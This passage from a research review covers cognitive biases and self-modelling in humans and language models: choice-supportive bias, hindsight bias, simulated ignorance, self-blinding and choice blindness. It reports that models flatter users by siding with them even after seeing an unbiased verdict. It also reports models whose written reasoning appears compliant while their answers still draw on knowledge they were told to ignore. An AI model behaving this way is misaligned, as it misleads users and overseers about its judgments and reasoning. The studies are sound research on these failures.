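| None | Hidden | +0.1 | −7.9 | −15.4 |
| None | Shown | +21.0 | +14.4 | +13.6 |
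| Supporting | Hidden | +5.1 | +2.7 | −1.5 |
| Supporting | Shown | +9.0 | +6.9 | +4.7 |
| Opposing | Hidden | −30.0 | −33.8 | −31.2 |
| Opposing | Shown | +8.6 | +0.7 | −25.0 |

When Gemma 3 27B could see its answer and the adviser disagreed, its confidence was almost exactly right on average, but only because its tendency to keep its answer happened to offset its overreaction to the advice. These errors didn't offset each other in GPT-4o, which changed its answer in 83.8 per cent of these cases. GPT-4o's confidence also fell 15 points when its answer was hidden and it received no advice, so being asked again may explain some of its underconfidence in the other conditions.

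After receiving advice, OpenAI's o1-preview changed its answer in 18.1 per cent of cases when its original answer was shown and 42.6 per cent when it was hidden. The researchers gave it only 150 questions per condition and couldn't measure its confidence. The advice had no effect on the answers of a small DeepSeek model.

Kumaran and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to Gemma's behaviour on a set of factual questions with four options. The model's only inputs were Gemma's initial confidence, the advice and whether the first answer was visible. Without further fitting, it predicted Gemma's behaviour well on a set of maths problems, so the pattern isn't limited to questions about latitude.

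These experiments tested no people, so the results don't show whether a person would weigh the same advice better than the models did. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) included 284 people, but in an evaluation task rather than one with advice of known accuracy. The study found that choice-supportive bias in models varied greatly with the prompt and grew when a model seemed to be in control of the choice. The bias may be weaker in larger models. Despite their bias, some models did better than people on similar tasks.

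### Three controls

A model might stick to a visible answer by copying it without reconsidering the question. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it always got right, and in some trials replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent for its real answer, so its final answer clearly depended on the question. But it kept the obviously wrong answer in about a quarter of cases, averaged over the kinds of advice, so copying may still play some part, especially on harder questions.

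Another possibility is that models give more weight to text in their context than to what they learned in training. The first answer is in the context, but the latitudes normally aren't. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities, with arbitrary four-letter names, and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. Gemma got 76 per cent of these questions right, about as many as before, and the bias was about as large. It changed its answer in 17.2 per cent of cases when its first answer was shown and 33.2 per cent when it was hidden.

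In the last control, the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another language model of similar size. The bias vanished. The rate of changes of mind was 33.2 per cent when the answer was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden. The researchers conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency and arises only when the model treats the visible answer as its own.

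The new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which the original prompt hadn't said about Gemma's own answer. In the main experiment, Gemma hardly ever changed its answer when an adviser with a stated accuracy supported its hidden first answer, so it did rely on another model's agreement. When the answer was attributed to a model of unknown accuracy, the same kind of agreement had no effect, possibly because the prompt said the accuracy was unknown. A better control would attribute the answer to another model and give that model Gemma's own accuracy of about 75 per cent.

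### Whose answer it is

Later experiments on newer models confirm that seeing an earlier answer usually makes a model keep it. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, had models answer factual questions and then showed them three scripted peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Hiding a model's own first answer changed how often it adopted the wrong one:

| Model | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
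|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% |

Llama went the other way, so the effect isn't universal. Its size also varies enormously between the models that do show it.

The evidence on ownership is more mixed. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested Qwen3.5-27B on 100 exam questions that it answers correctly only some of the time. The model first wrote a few sentences of reasoning and an answer. Ni then put this text back into the conversation, either as the model's own previous turn or as another participant's solution, and followed it with a note that gave a wrong answer. When the model's first answer had been right, the text reduced the note's effect by 22.3 percentage points when presented as the model's own and by 22.2 points when presented as another participant's. When the note included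 a persuasive false argument, the reductions were 16.3 and 15.8 points.

These results suggest that most of the protection came from the content of the text rather than from its author, but Ni can't rule out a difference of about five points. The text also included reasoning, while Gemma saw only a letter. Ni tested an answer without reasoning, attributed to another participant, which is the closest match to the control with Gemma. The model failed to finish about a fifth of its replies in that condition, and the result was inconclusive.

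Other experiments vary only the stated source of a position. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, moral dilemmas to rate on a seven-point scale. They then showed each model a rating that differed from its usual one and described it as an earlier answer from the model itself, the user or another AI. Models were more influenced by ratings presented as their own. In *Who Flips?* (2026), all seven models gave up their answers more often, by an average of 7.1 percentage points, when the prompt said that a counterargument came from their own earlier session.

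In both of these experiments, the label led models away from their real answers. This looks more like trust in anything labelled as their own work than a drive to stand by a choice they had made. Such trust could be reasonable for a model that is usually right.

This trust may also be quite weak. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, asked 40 versions of language models to rate answers on a seven-point scale. The models rated the same text only 0.105 points higher when it was labelled as their own rather than another model's. In a related test, all 34 versions tested corrected every wrong answer, whichever label it carried.

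### Self-consistency or habit

A model could also have learned to keep its answers from its training text, where someone who writes "my answer is b" usually goes on to defend b. In Kumaran's last control, this account predicts the same results as a drive for self-consistency, since people have much less reason to defend what somebody else said. The wording of the prompt may strengthen the habit, because offering the model a chance to change its original answer "if you want" makes keeping that answer the default.

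Researchers can narrow down the source of the habit by testing base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained to be assistants. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested 22 open models, three of them base models. Each conversation contained two yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?". Armstrong wrote the answer to the first question into the model's turn and measured how changing it from no to yes affected the model's answer to the second.

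The first answer affected the second in both the base models and the assistants, so training as an assistant can't be the only source of the effect, though that training does seem to modify it. Armstrong found a direction in each model's activations that carried most of the first answer's influence, and pushed the activations along it. This moved the second answer the opposite way for 0 to 21 per cent of questions in the three base models, and for 14 to 49 per cent in the assistants built from them.

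Further training can also change how often a model revises its answer after a challenge. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on one kind of first-person reaction shifted this rate by 19 to 23 percentage points in three separate runs. The shift was only about one point in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too sensitive to opposing advice, because such training rewards deference.

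Armstrong's models were also responding to answers that they hadn't chosen. Huang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, similarly planted answers to 240 moral questions in the model's turn, and these were sometimes the opposite of its usual view. Every model tested kept these opposite answers more often than it would have given them if asked afresh. Huang also planted a rationale with the answer, which made the models less likely to change it when challenged. Filler of the same length that claimed careful thought but gave no argument had much of the same effect.

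Choice-supportive bias is supposed to come from having made a choice. If an answer that an experimenter wrote produces as much bias as the model's own answer, the answer only needs to appear in the model's turn. On present evidence, the simpler explanation is that the model has learned to stay consistent with whatever the context presents as its own words. Kumaran and colleagues may mean only this by a drive for self-consistency, and people may have a similar tendency. But this tendency doesn't show that a model remembers choosing or cares about having been right.

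### Stubbornness, deference and rational revision

A model that rarely changes its answers could be sensible or stubborn. To tell which, an experimenter has to measure both how often it gives up right answers after bad advice and how often it corrects wrong answers after good advice. Both rates are low for a stubborn model and often high for a deferential one. A rational model keeps most of its right answers and corrects most of its wrong ones, as far as its information allows.

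Ni measured both rates. In the table, an argument means a false one for wrong advice and a true one for correct advice.

| Advice | Model's first reasoning and answer | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare note | Not shown | 27.6% | 80.2% |
| Bare note | Shown | 1.9% | 23.3% |
| Note with argument | Not shown | 40.2% | 95.0% |
| Note with argument | Shown | 20.5% | 71.4% |

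When the model couldn't see its first answer, it often deferred to a note without an argument from an unidentified participant. When it could see the answer, it resisted good advice as well as bad. Some of this resistance appeared even without advice, since the model corrected 21.4 per cent of its wrong answers when simply asked again and 8.5 per cent when it could see its earlier reasoning. Arguments still changed its answer fairly often, and true arguments did so far more often than false ones.

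Telling a model to stick to its own answer has the same drawback. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compared ways of making 23 open models less willing to follow a unanimously wrong group. Instructions to favour their own answers made the models reject right groups as well as wrong ones. Hussain and Nielbo explain that a model has only its own answer and the group's as evidence, so an instruction can shift its preference between the two without making it better at judging when the group is right.

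Confidence could make revision more selective if the model gave up answers it had low confidence in and kept those it had high confidence in. An ideal observer does this, and Gemma did to some extent, though its switching points were far too high. How well this works depends on metacognitive sensitivity, because a subject who is equally confident in every answer cannot use confidence to tell which ones are wrong.

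A model may also change its answer without changing the assessment behind it. Ni and Zou asked questions with an unstated middle step, such as the city where someone was born when the question asked for the country. They looked for this step in the activations of models that had adopted the group's wrong answer. When the first answer was hidden, they could still detect the original middle step more often than an unrelated one in all four models.

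Ni and Zou also strengthened the original middle step in the activations of Qwen3.5-4B. This made the original answer the most likely one in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent when they strengthened an unrelated step. They caution that a model may represent a fact without believing it. Still, some of these models seem to have deferred to the group while continuing to work out the grounds for their own answer. A researcher who only counted changed answers would record these models as persuaded.

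## Working out what one would have decided without a piece of information

People sometimes need to keep information out of a decision. A juror may have to disregard a witness's testimony, and an employer may want to ignore a candidate's accent. To do this properly, they have to work out what they would have decided without the information. A self-model could help, but knowing the information tends to make this harder.

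### Hindsight bias

Once people know how something turned out, they usually think it was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Before estimating, some students also read a sentence stating that one of the four had happened, which was false in three of its four versions.

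| Outcome | Estimate with no outcome given | Estimate after reading that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four stories. Naming an outcome raised its estimated probability every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won gave a lot of weight to the fact that the British officers had learned caution, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it much less.

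Raising the estimate after learning the outcome isn't necessarily a mistake. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four such wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If they win a fifth, she should raise her estimate of their chances, from 50 to 60 per cent if she goes by the record alone. In a second experiment, 80 students read an outcome and had to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. They mistakenly overestimated how much they would have foreseen. In a third experiment, people made the same mistake about what others had foreseen.

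FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. The successful one repeated the second experiment, the most relevant here, with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.6 standard deviations.

### Playing as though one didn't know

Fischhoff's students had to estimate numerically what they would have believed without a piece of information, whereas Mazor et al. had people act as if they didn't have it. They recruited 1,001 adults, 500 to play Battleship online and 501 to play Hangman. In this version of Battleship, a player clicks on squares in a five-by-five grid to find three ships in as few clicks as possible. In Hangman, a player guesses letters to uncover a word, knowing its length and category, such as fruits or US states.

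Everyone played five ordinary games and five in which the solution stayed on the screen. Crosses marked the ships, and Hangman players had to type the word before they began. When the solution was visible, players were told to act as if they had no hints, and they were promised a bonus if their clicks and timing looked like those of people who had none. Some players pretended first and others played normally first. The main results held when Mazor et al. looked only at the kind of game each person played first, so pretenders weren't just copying their own recent ordinary games.

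In Battleship, pretenders needed about as many clicks as real players. In Hangman, they made about one more mistake per word, but the words that led to more mistakes in real games also tended to lead to more in pretend games. The rank correlation was 0.97, where 1 would mean that the words were in the same order in both.

Pretenders' guesses also made sense for someone who didn't know the solution. After every click, Mazor et al. calculated how likely each remaining square was to contain part of a ship. Pretenders chose likely squares more often than chance would predict, even when the researchers counted only their misses, though less often than real players did. For example, a player who has just hit both squares of a two-square boat may wonder whether she has found part of the three-square submarine. If the submarine was still afloat, real players clicked on a neighbouring square to check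 52 per cent of the time, and pretenders did so 22 per cent of the time, even though they could see what they had hit. If they had already sunk the submarine, both groups did so 4 per cent of the time.

Pretenders also roughly matched the timing of real players' guesses. Real players guessed faster when the guess turned out to be a hit, slowed down on the guess after a hit, and took longest when they were moderately uncertain. All three patterns appeared in the pretend games.

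### Where the pretence failed

Pretenders in Battleship exaggerated the difference in timing between hits and misses, although those in Hangman didn't. In both games, pretenders also produced too many average games and too few very lucky or unlucky ones.

| Measure | Real games | Pretend games |
|---|---|---|
| Battleship: average number of clicks | 15.94 | 16.11 |
| Hangman: average number of wrong letters | 1.94 | 2.80 |
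| Battleship: time saved on hits compared with misses | 109 ms | 293 ms |
| Hangman: time saved on hits compared with misses | 386 ms | 297 ms |
| Battleship: standard deviation of misses | 2.60 | 1.61 |
| Hangman: standard deviation of misses | 2.65 | 1.53 |

Pretenders underestimated how hard DALAI LAMA is to guess and overestimated the difficulty of easy words such as IOWA. Each pretender's games also resembled one another more than a real player's did. In Hangman, pretenders tended to open with the same letter whatever the word's category and length, and relied more on letters that are common in English.

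The clearest failure came when players had to finish a half-completed game of Hangman. One puzzle was a fruit, "_A_A_A", and another was a body part beginning with HA. In the fruit puzzle, half the pretenders knew the answer was BANANA and half knew it was PAPAYA, but a good pretender should have made the same guess in either case.

| First guess | Real players | Pretenders who knew the obvious word | Pretenders who knew the other word |
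|---|---|---|---|
| B or N, which fit BANANA | 90% | 78% | 29% (PAPAYA) |
| A letter that fits HAND | 75% | 79% | 39% (HAIR) |

Many of those who knew the answer was PAPAYA chose letters that fit neither fruit. They seem to have realised that PAPAYA would be hard to guess, and so avoided P, but they don't seem to have realised that BANANA would have come to mind at once. Mazor et al. suggest that people can observe themselves weighing possibilities but can't observe how those possibilities occur to them. A Battleship player can simulate herself choosing between possible arrangements of ships, because the rules determine them all, whereas a Hangman player has to simulate a word coming to mind.

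After playing, participants watched replays of other people's games and judged who had been pretending. They were right 51 per cent of the time in both games, no better than chance. A simple classifier using only a player's typical decision time, the quality of their guesses and the number of irrational guesses was right 72 per cent of the time in Battleship and 60 per cent in Hangman. The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, since the classifier could learn from labelled games, but it shows that pretending left traces the judges missed, even though they had just pretended themselves.

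### Simulation or suppression?

If a pretender could push the solution out of her mind, she could just play the game without simulating anything or needing a self-model. Mazor et al. can't fully rule this out, but they give reasons to doubt it. They made suppression hard by keeping the solution in view. Other research has found that people who try to suppress a thought often think about it more. When asked how they had done the task, only 32 Battleship players and 10 Hangman players mentioned suppression, and the main results held when these players were excluded.

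The best argument concerns the form of the errors. If a player tried to ignore the solution and partly failed, a different solution would influence her guesses in each game, so her games should differ from one another more than usual, but players' games differed less. Overacting is also hard to explain as a failure to ignore the solution, whereas someone working from a simplified picture of how she plays might well exaggerate its main features.

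This is good evidence that suppression doesn't fully explain the results. Players could still be doing both, partly ignoring the solution and also avoiding suspiciously short or long games. Mazor et al. suggest that a person may have to suppress the first word that comes to mind before simulating not knowing it.

It is less clear that pretenders use a model of themselves. The instructions asked players to resemble other people who had no hints, so a pretender could have imitated a typical player. Epley and Dunning's students predicted their peers better than themselves, which suggests that people have a usable picture of others. An experimenter could test whether Ada is modeling herself by checking whether her pretend games are closer to her own real games than to Ben's. If they aren't, she may be relying on a model of people in general that happens to fit her too.

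### Noticing that something is missing

Someone who pretends not to know something imagines lacking information that she has. Mazor argues that people do something like the reverse whenever they conclude that a thing is absent, because they have to imagine what they would have noticed if it had been there, as the shopper did with the durian.

A short calculation shows how much depends on what she knows about her sense of smell. Let *p* be the probability, before she sniffs, that the shop has a durian, and let *d* be the probability that she would smell one if it did. If she never imagines the smell, then

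*P*(durian | no smell) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose *p* is 50 per cent. If *d*, her chance of smelling a durian that is there, is 95 per cent, then smelling nothing lowers the probability of a durian to about 5 per cent. If she has a cold and *d* is only 50 per cent, smelling nothing lowers it only to 33 per cent. She smells nothing in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how well she can smell.

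Mazor generalizes the point using a distinction from the linguist Benoît de Cornulier. One way to know whether something is true is to have evidence either way, as when a clock shows whether it is past three. The other is to know that you would know if it were true. For example, you can be sure that you have never met a new colleague because you would remember her face, even though you have no memory of not having met her.

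Experiments on visual search fit this account. People spot an orange shape among red and green ones immediately, however many there are, because it seems to jump out. They are just as quick to report that there is no orange shape, so they must be relying on an expectation that one would have jumped out. This expectation can also be wrong. People notice a backwards N among ordinary Ns at once, but when there isn't one, they search slowly through all the letters before saying so. Mazor suggests that their self-model leaves out the fact that an unfamiliar letter stands out. As with PAPAYA, people don't anticipate what would have grabbed their attention.

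Research on memory provides causal evidence that people's beliefs about memory affect what they conclude they haven't seen. Strack, Förster and Werth varied only these beliefs, leading one group to think that common words are easier to remember than rare ones and another group to think the opposite. In a later memory test, people in the first group were more likely to say that a common word was new, apparently because they reasoned that they would have remembered it if they had seen it before.

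Some philosophers hold instead that people perceive absence directly. Anna Farennikova describes returning to a café table and seeing at once that her laptop has gone, because the scene doesn't match what she expected. Mazor replies that if a waiter were standing in front of the table, the scene also wouldn't match her expectation, but she wouldn't conclude that the laptop was missing, because she takes into account what she could have seen. Another possibility is that people learn from practice when to stop searching. Mazor argues that such accounts either fail to cover some cases or implicitly rely on a self-model.

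The self-model in these examples can be very simple, perhaps no more than a threshold for giving up a search. It also needn't involve privileged access, since a friend who knew the shopper had a cold would doubt her conclusion for the same reason she should.

### Decisions without race and gender

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether a language model can work out what it would have decided without a piece of information in its prompt. To find out what it would actually have decided, they deleted that information and asked again.

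The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, both old by now. Christian and Mazor wrote 65 scenarios that called for a yes or no about somebody, such as whether to approve a loan or give a promotion. "Yes" was always the favourable answer. Each scenario came in eight versions that combined two genders with four races, and in a blinded version that mentioned neither and used "they". The response was the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no":

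*r* = *z*(yes) − *z*(no)

The researchers measured how far *r* moved, in either direction, between the full and blinded versions of a scenario. For GPT-4.1 the average was 3.85, so adding race and gender typically multiplied or divided the odds of a "yes" by about 47. They then told the models, in several different ways, to disregard race and gender.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1: distance from blinded answer | Qwen2.5-7B: distance from blinded answer |
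|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| What would you have decided if you didn't know? | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Consider only a redacted copy of the scenario | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction moved both models further from their blinded answers, and the most direct request for self-simulation moved them furthest. For the redacted copy, the model had already seen the full scenario in the same conversation and was told to imagine that it hadn't.

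Christian and Mazor also tested whether the models systematically favoured some groups. The first three instructions reduced these preferences but did not remove them. With the redacted copy, no significant preference remained. A model can therefore treat groups more equally on average while its individual decisions move further from those it would make without the information. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 normally favoured men slightly, but it favoured women when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender. It may have overcorrected for a bias it expected to have.

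Logits can make these shifts look larger than they are. A model that goes from 99 to 99.99 per cent "yes" has moved by 4.6 logits, but it still says "yes" nearly every time. Some of the movement may also come from the extra wording rather than from failed self-simulation, because the instructions often made a model more inclined to say "yes" in general. Adding the same instruction to a blinded scenario would be a useful control. Even so, neither model showed any sign that it could reproduce its blinded answer on request.

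### Asking a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns its answer. A model can leave a fact out of the prompt to get the decision it would have made without that fact.

The models sometimes did this without being told to. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool 24 per cent of the time and Qwen 30 per cent. When asked what they would have decided if they hadn't known the person's race or gender, GPT-4.1 used it 35 per cent of the time and Qwen 8 per cent. They almost never used it when the scenario mentioned no race or gender, or when the instruction was not to discriminate. After the first two instructions, GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in its calls, but it often revealed the gender by writing "he" or "she". It did so in 33 per cent of calls after the instruction to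 ignore race and gender. Qwen left in a gendered pronoun 78 per cent of the time. Sometimes a model left out the question.

To see what would happen with a proper call, the researchers wrote the blinded prompt themselves and showed each model its copy's answer. If *b* is the probability that the copy says "yes", the model's final probability of a "yes" is

*P*(yes) = *b* · *p*₁ + (1 − *b*) · *p*₀

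where *p*₁ is the probability that the model says "yes" after its copy does, and *p*₀ is the probability that it says "yes" after its copy says "no". Suppose *b* is 80 per cent, *p*₁ is 95 per cent and *p*₀ is 10 per cent. The model then says "yes" 78 per cent of the time, very close to its blinded rate. A model that always deferred would match that rate exactly.

Both models mostly deferred. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than when they were given no instruction, and they no longer showed a significant preference for any group.

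This is a practical way to make a model's decisions fairer, but it stands in for a self-model and doesn't show that the model has one. The model reads its counterfactual decision from the tool's output, which anyone else with access to the same model could also do. Recognising that one can't set a fact aside and needs help does require some self-knowledge. The evidence for that recognition is the models' own use of the tool, which was inconsistent.

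### Whose side of the dispute

The second half of the study concerns sycophancy. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, for example between flatmates who disagree about washing up, with one paragraph from each party's point of view. In the prompt, they labelled one paragraph "my side of the story" and the other "their side", and asked the model which party it would side with. Swapping the labels changed only which party was the user.

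Both models supported a position much more strongly when it belonged to the user, by 16.1 logits in Qwen and 9.3 in GPT-4.1. Asking them to ignore who the user was, or to answer as if they didn't know, left a large bias in Qwen and a smaller one in GPT-4.1. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic turned it against the user by 5.9 logits. Here too, the model apparently corrected for a bias without an accurate estimate of its size.

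The blinded copy saw the same two paragraphs under labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". Showing the models its verdict reduced the bias far more than any instruction did, but some remained, because the models deferred selectively. GPT-4.1 followed its copy 83 per cent of the time when the copy favoured the user and 76 per cent when it didn't. For Qwen the rates were 94 and 89 per cent. (The paper also gives Qwen an overall rate of 85 per cent, which can't be right if both of those figures cover the same cases.)

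Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", since they sided with the user despite having seen an unbiased verdict. This seems too strong. The label "my side" was still in the context and could still raise the logit for "You", so a weaker version of the original bias would produce the same gap. To override the verdict knowingly, a model would have to represent the copy's verdict as what it would itself have said without the label, and the experiment doesn't show that it does. Attributing the same verdict to a different model, as in the experiments on advice, might help test this. If the models overrode it equally often, that would suggest it made no difference that the verdict was their own.

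The models also used the tool poorly on their own. Qwen almost never called it in these disputes. GPT-4.1 called it in roughly 20 to 70 per cent of cases, but most often when the prompt contained no instruction about bias. Its calls also often left out necessary details.

### Newer models

No published study appears to have had language models play Battleship or Hangman while pretending not to know the solution, but several studies from 2026 test whether newer models can act as if they lacked knowledge they have.

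The nearest experiment is about forecasting. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5.1, questions such as whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, and told them to use only knowledge from before that year. The answers to about 200 of the questions had come out before the models' training data ended, so the models had to pretend not to know them. The answers to about 275 others came out later, so the models couldn't have learned them in training. Without the instruction, the models had much better Brier scores on the first set, and the instruction removed only 48 per cent of this advantage. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, so a difference in difficulty can't explain much of the advantage that remained.

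A gap in Brier scores remained even when models wrote out their reasoning under the instruction. It was 0.097 for models specially trained in reasoning and 0.067 for the others. At least 98 per cent of the traces in each group contained no reference to later events, so a reader would have thought that the models were complying.

A model could also close the gap without simulating its own earlier forecasts. If it answered 50 per cent to every question, its Brier score would be 0.25, close to the 0.24 that the models averaged on questions they couldn't know the answer to. Li and colleagues found that the models still couldn't close the gap.

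A similar gap between what models say and what they do appears in simulated surveys. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families play people who had never heard of a particular product or organisation. Two of the models were each asked 96 times, in character, whether they knew of it, and they always said no. The researchers then compared the characters' ratings of real things with their ratings of invented things that had similar names, such as psyllium husk and "psyllyer humb". On a scale from 1 to 7, the characters rated real things with good reputations 0.32 points higher than the matching invented ones.

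A person who had really never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer the real name if it sounds more natural. The results for household chemicals are harder to explain that way. Characters rated chemicals with favourable facts on record 0.29 points above their twins, but rated those with unfavourable facts 0.57 points below. A preference for natural-sounding names would raise both ratings. Lee and colleagues had no human ratings for comparison, and their matching of names was imperfect, but knowledge of the actual chemicals seems to have affected the answers.

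The best results for recent models come from role-play. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had a model play a character who, for instance, overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. The model understands Spanish but the character doesn't, so when a companion asks what the mechanics said, the character shouldn't mention a mirror or a warehouse. Each scene has a twin with a different object and place. To correct for lucky guesses, the score is how often replies mention their own scene's fact minus how often they mention the twin's.

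Eleven open models scored 67 percentage points on average when the character couldn't understand the speech, and 72 when the character couldn't hear it. Most of them broke the restriction even though they could correctly state what the character had perceived. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 scored at most 1 point, and Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5.4. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 26 points for speech the character couldn't understand, but 3 when allowed more reasoning.

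These successes show that some models can avoid revealing a fact, which is easier than pretending in Mazor's sense. The character only has to say that she didn't understand, whereas a Hangman player who knows the word is PAPAYA has to produce the wrong guess she would have made without knowing it. The role-play results also depended on the format. When Zhang rearranged the description of the scene and changed the wording around it, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13. The reliable remedy was to withhold the information from the model, as Christian and Mazor did. Models that received only what the character could observe stopped revealing the hidden fact and still reported everything the character was free to say.

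## Noticing that one's choice has been swapped

People can usually say what they just chose and why. To test how well they know this, experimenters secretly replace a person's choice with the option she rejected and ask her why she chose it. If she doesn't notice the swap, psychologists call this choice blindness.

### The card trick

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) introduced the procedure. An experimenter holds up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant points to the one she finds more attractive. The experimenter lays the photographs face down and slides her choice across the table. She picks it up and explains why she chose it. On some trials, the experimenter has hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph. He slides that copy across and covers the original with his sleeve, so she picks up the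 face she rejected.

Each participant saw 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenters swapped the seventh, tenth and fourteenth choices. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces were less alike. Afterwards, the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, explained the trick, and let anyone who then claimed to have noticed pick out the swapped faces. Even with these claims included, participants noticed no more than 26 per cent of the swaps.

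The experimenters also described such a swap to the participants who had shown no sign of noticing one and asked whether they would notice it, and 84 per cent said they would.

The reasons people gave for swapped choices were about as long, detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for real ones. Some reasons mentioned a feature that only the swapped face had, so they can't have been the reasons for the original choice. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman said they liked her dark hair. Other reasons fitted only the original face, such as praise for the woman's smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Many, such as "she has a nice face", could have applied to either.

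### Reversed opinions

Most people don't care much about strangers' faces, so the same laboratory tried moral opinions. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. One statement was that governments ought to forbid large-scale surveillance of email. When a participant turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing the opposite statements beside the ratings she had written. The researchers then asked her to read out three statements, two of them reversed, and explain her ratings. Someone who had wanted to forbid surveillance now appeared to support it.

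People corrected a little under half of the reversals, usually by saying they must have misread the statement. But 69 per cent accepted at least one, and 53 per cent argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once, according to three raters who didn't know what that view was. People noticed more often when they had given a more extreme rating, though they still missed 31 per cent of the reversals when their rating was at either end of the scale. People who considered their moral opinions strong in general were no more likely to notice.

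Unlike the people who chose faces, these participants had a reason to accept the reversal. The false opinion was in front of them with their own handwriting beside it, and it is often sensible to trust a written record over one's memory.

### Effects on later preferences

A swap can also change what people prefer later. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people choose between the same kinds of faces again, and their later choices reflected the false preferences. This resembles choice-supportive bias, except that people only believed they had made the choice. The Choice Blindness Lab at Lund University lists a 2018 paper by Strandberg and colleagues on lasting changes in political attitudes.

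The evidence on voting is mixed. In a Swedish experiment, reversing people's answers to a political survey shifted their voting intentions. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues ran a similar experiment online before Argentina's 2015 presidential election (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). Participants left 55 per cent of the 4,848 reversed answers uncorrected. The website then told them that their opinions were closer to those of the candidate they opposed. Only 5.0 per cent changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9 per cent of a control group whose answers were unaltered, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Argentine politics was highly polarised at the time, and the participants may have cared more about the candidates than about the survey.

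### Not noticing or not saying

All of these detection rates depend on participants reporting the swap. A participant might notice the wrong face but say nothing because she assumes that she misremembered, that the experimenter made a mistake or that it was part of the study.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested whether people notice that their choice has been swapped. They ran two computer experiments, one with 41 people choosing between colour photographs and one with 23 choosing between black-and-white faces. The computer swapped 8 of each person's 30 choices. At the end, participants saw all the pairs again and picked out the ones they thought had been swapped.

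| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Reported swaps picked out later | 87% | 53% |
| Unreported swaps picked out later | 83% | 29% |
| Unswapped choices picked out by mistake | 3% | 9% |

Ten people in the photograph experiment never reported a swap, but they later identified an average of nearly seven of the eight swaps. Nine of the ten said they had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment.

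Grassi and colleagues estimate that people noticed about 65 per cent of the swaps they didn't report. This figure combines two very different results, and it takes no account of lucky guesses or of noticed swaps that people later forgot. A rough correction is possible. Let *x* be the share of unreported swaps that people noticed, *s* the share of noticed swaps they can pick out later, and *f* the share of choices they pick out by mistake. The share of unreported swaps they pick out should then be

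*m* = *s* · *x* + *f* · (1 − *x*)

If people remember the swaps they noticed silently as well as those they reported, the second row of the table gives *s*. The formula then gives an *x* of about 96 per cent for photographs and 47 per cent for faces. The figure for faces is based on only 68 swaps, but it suggests that people may miss many swaps of unfamiliar faces, which the original experiment used.

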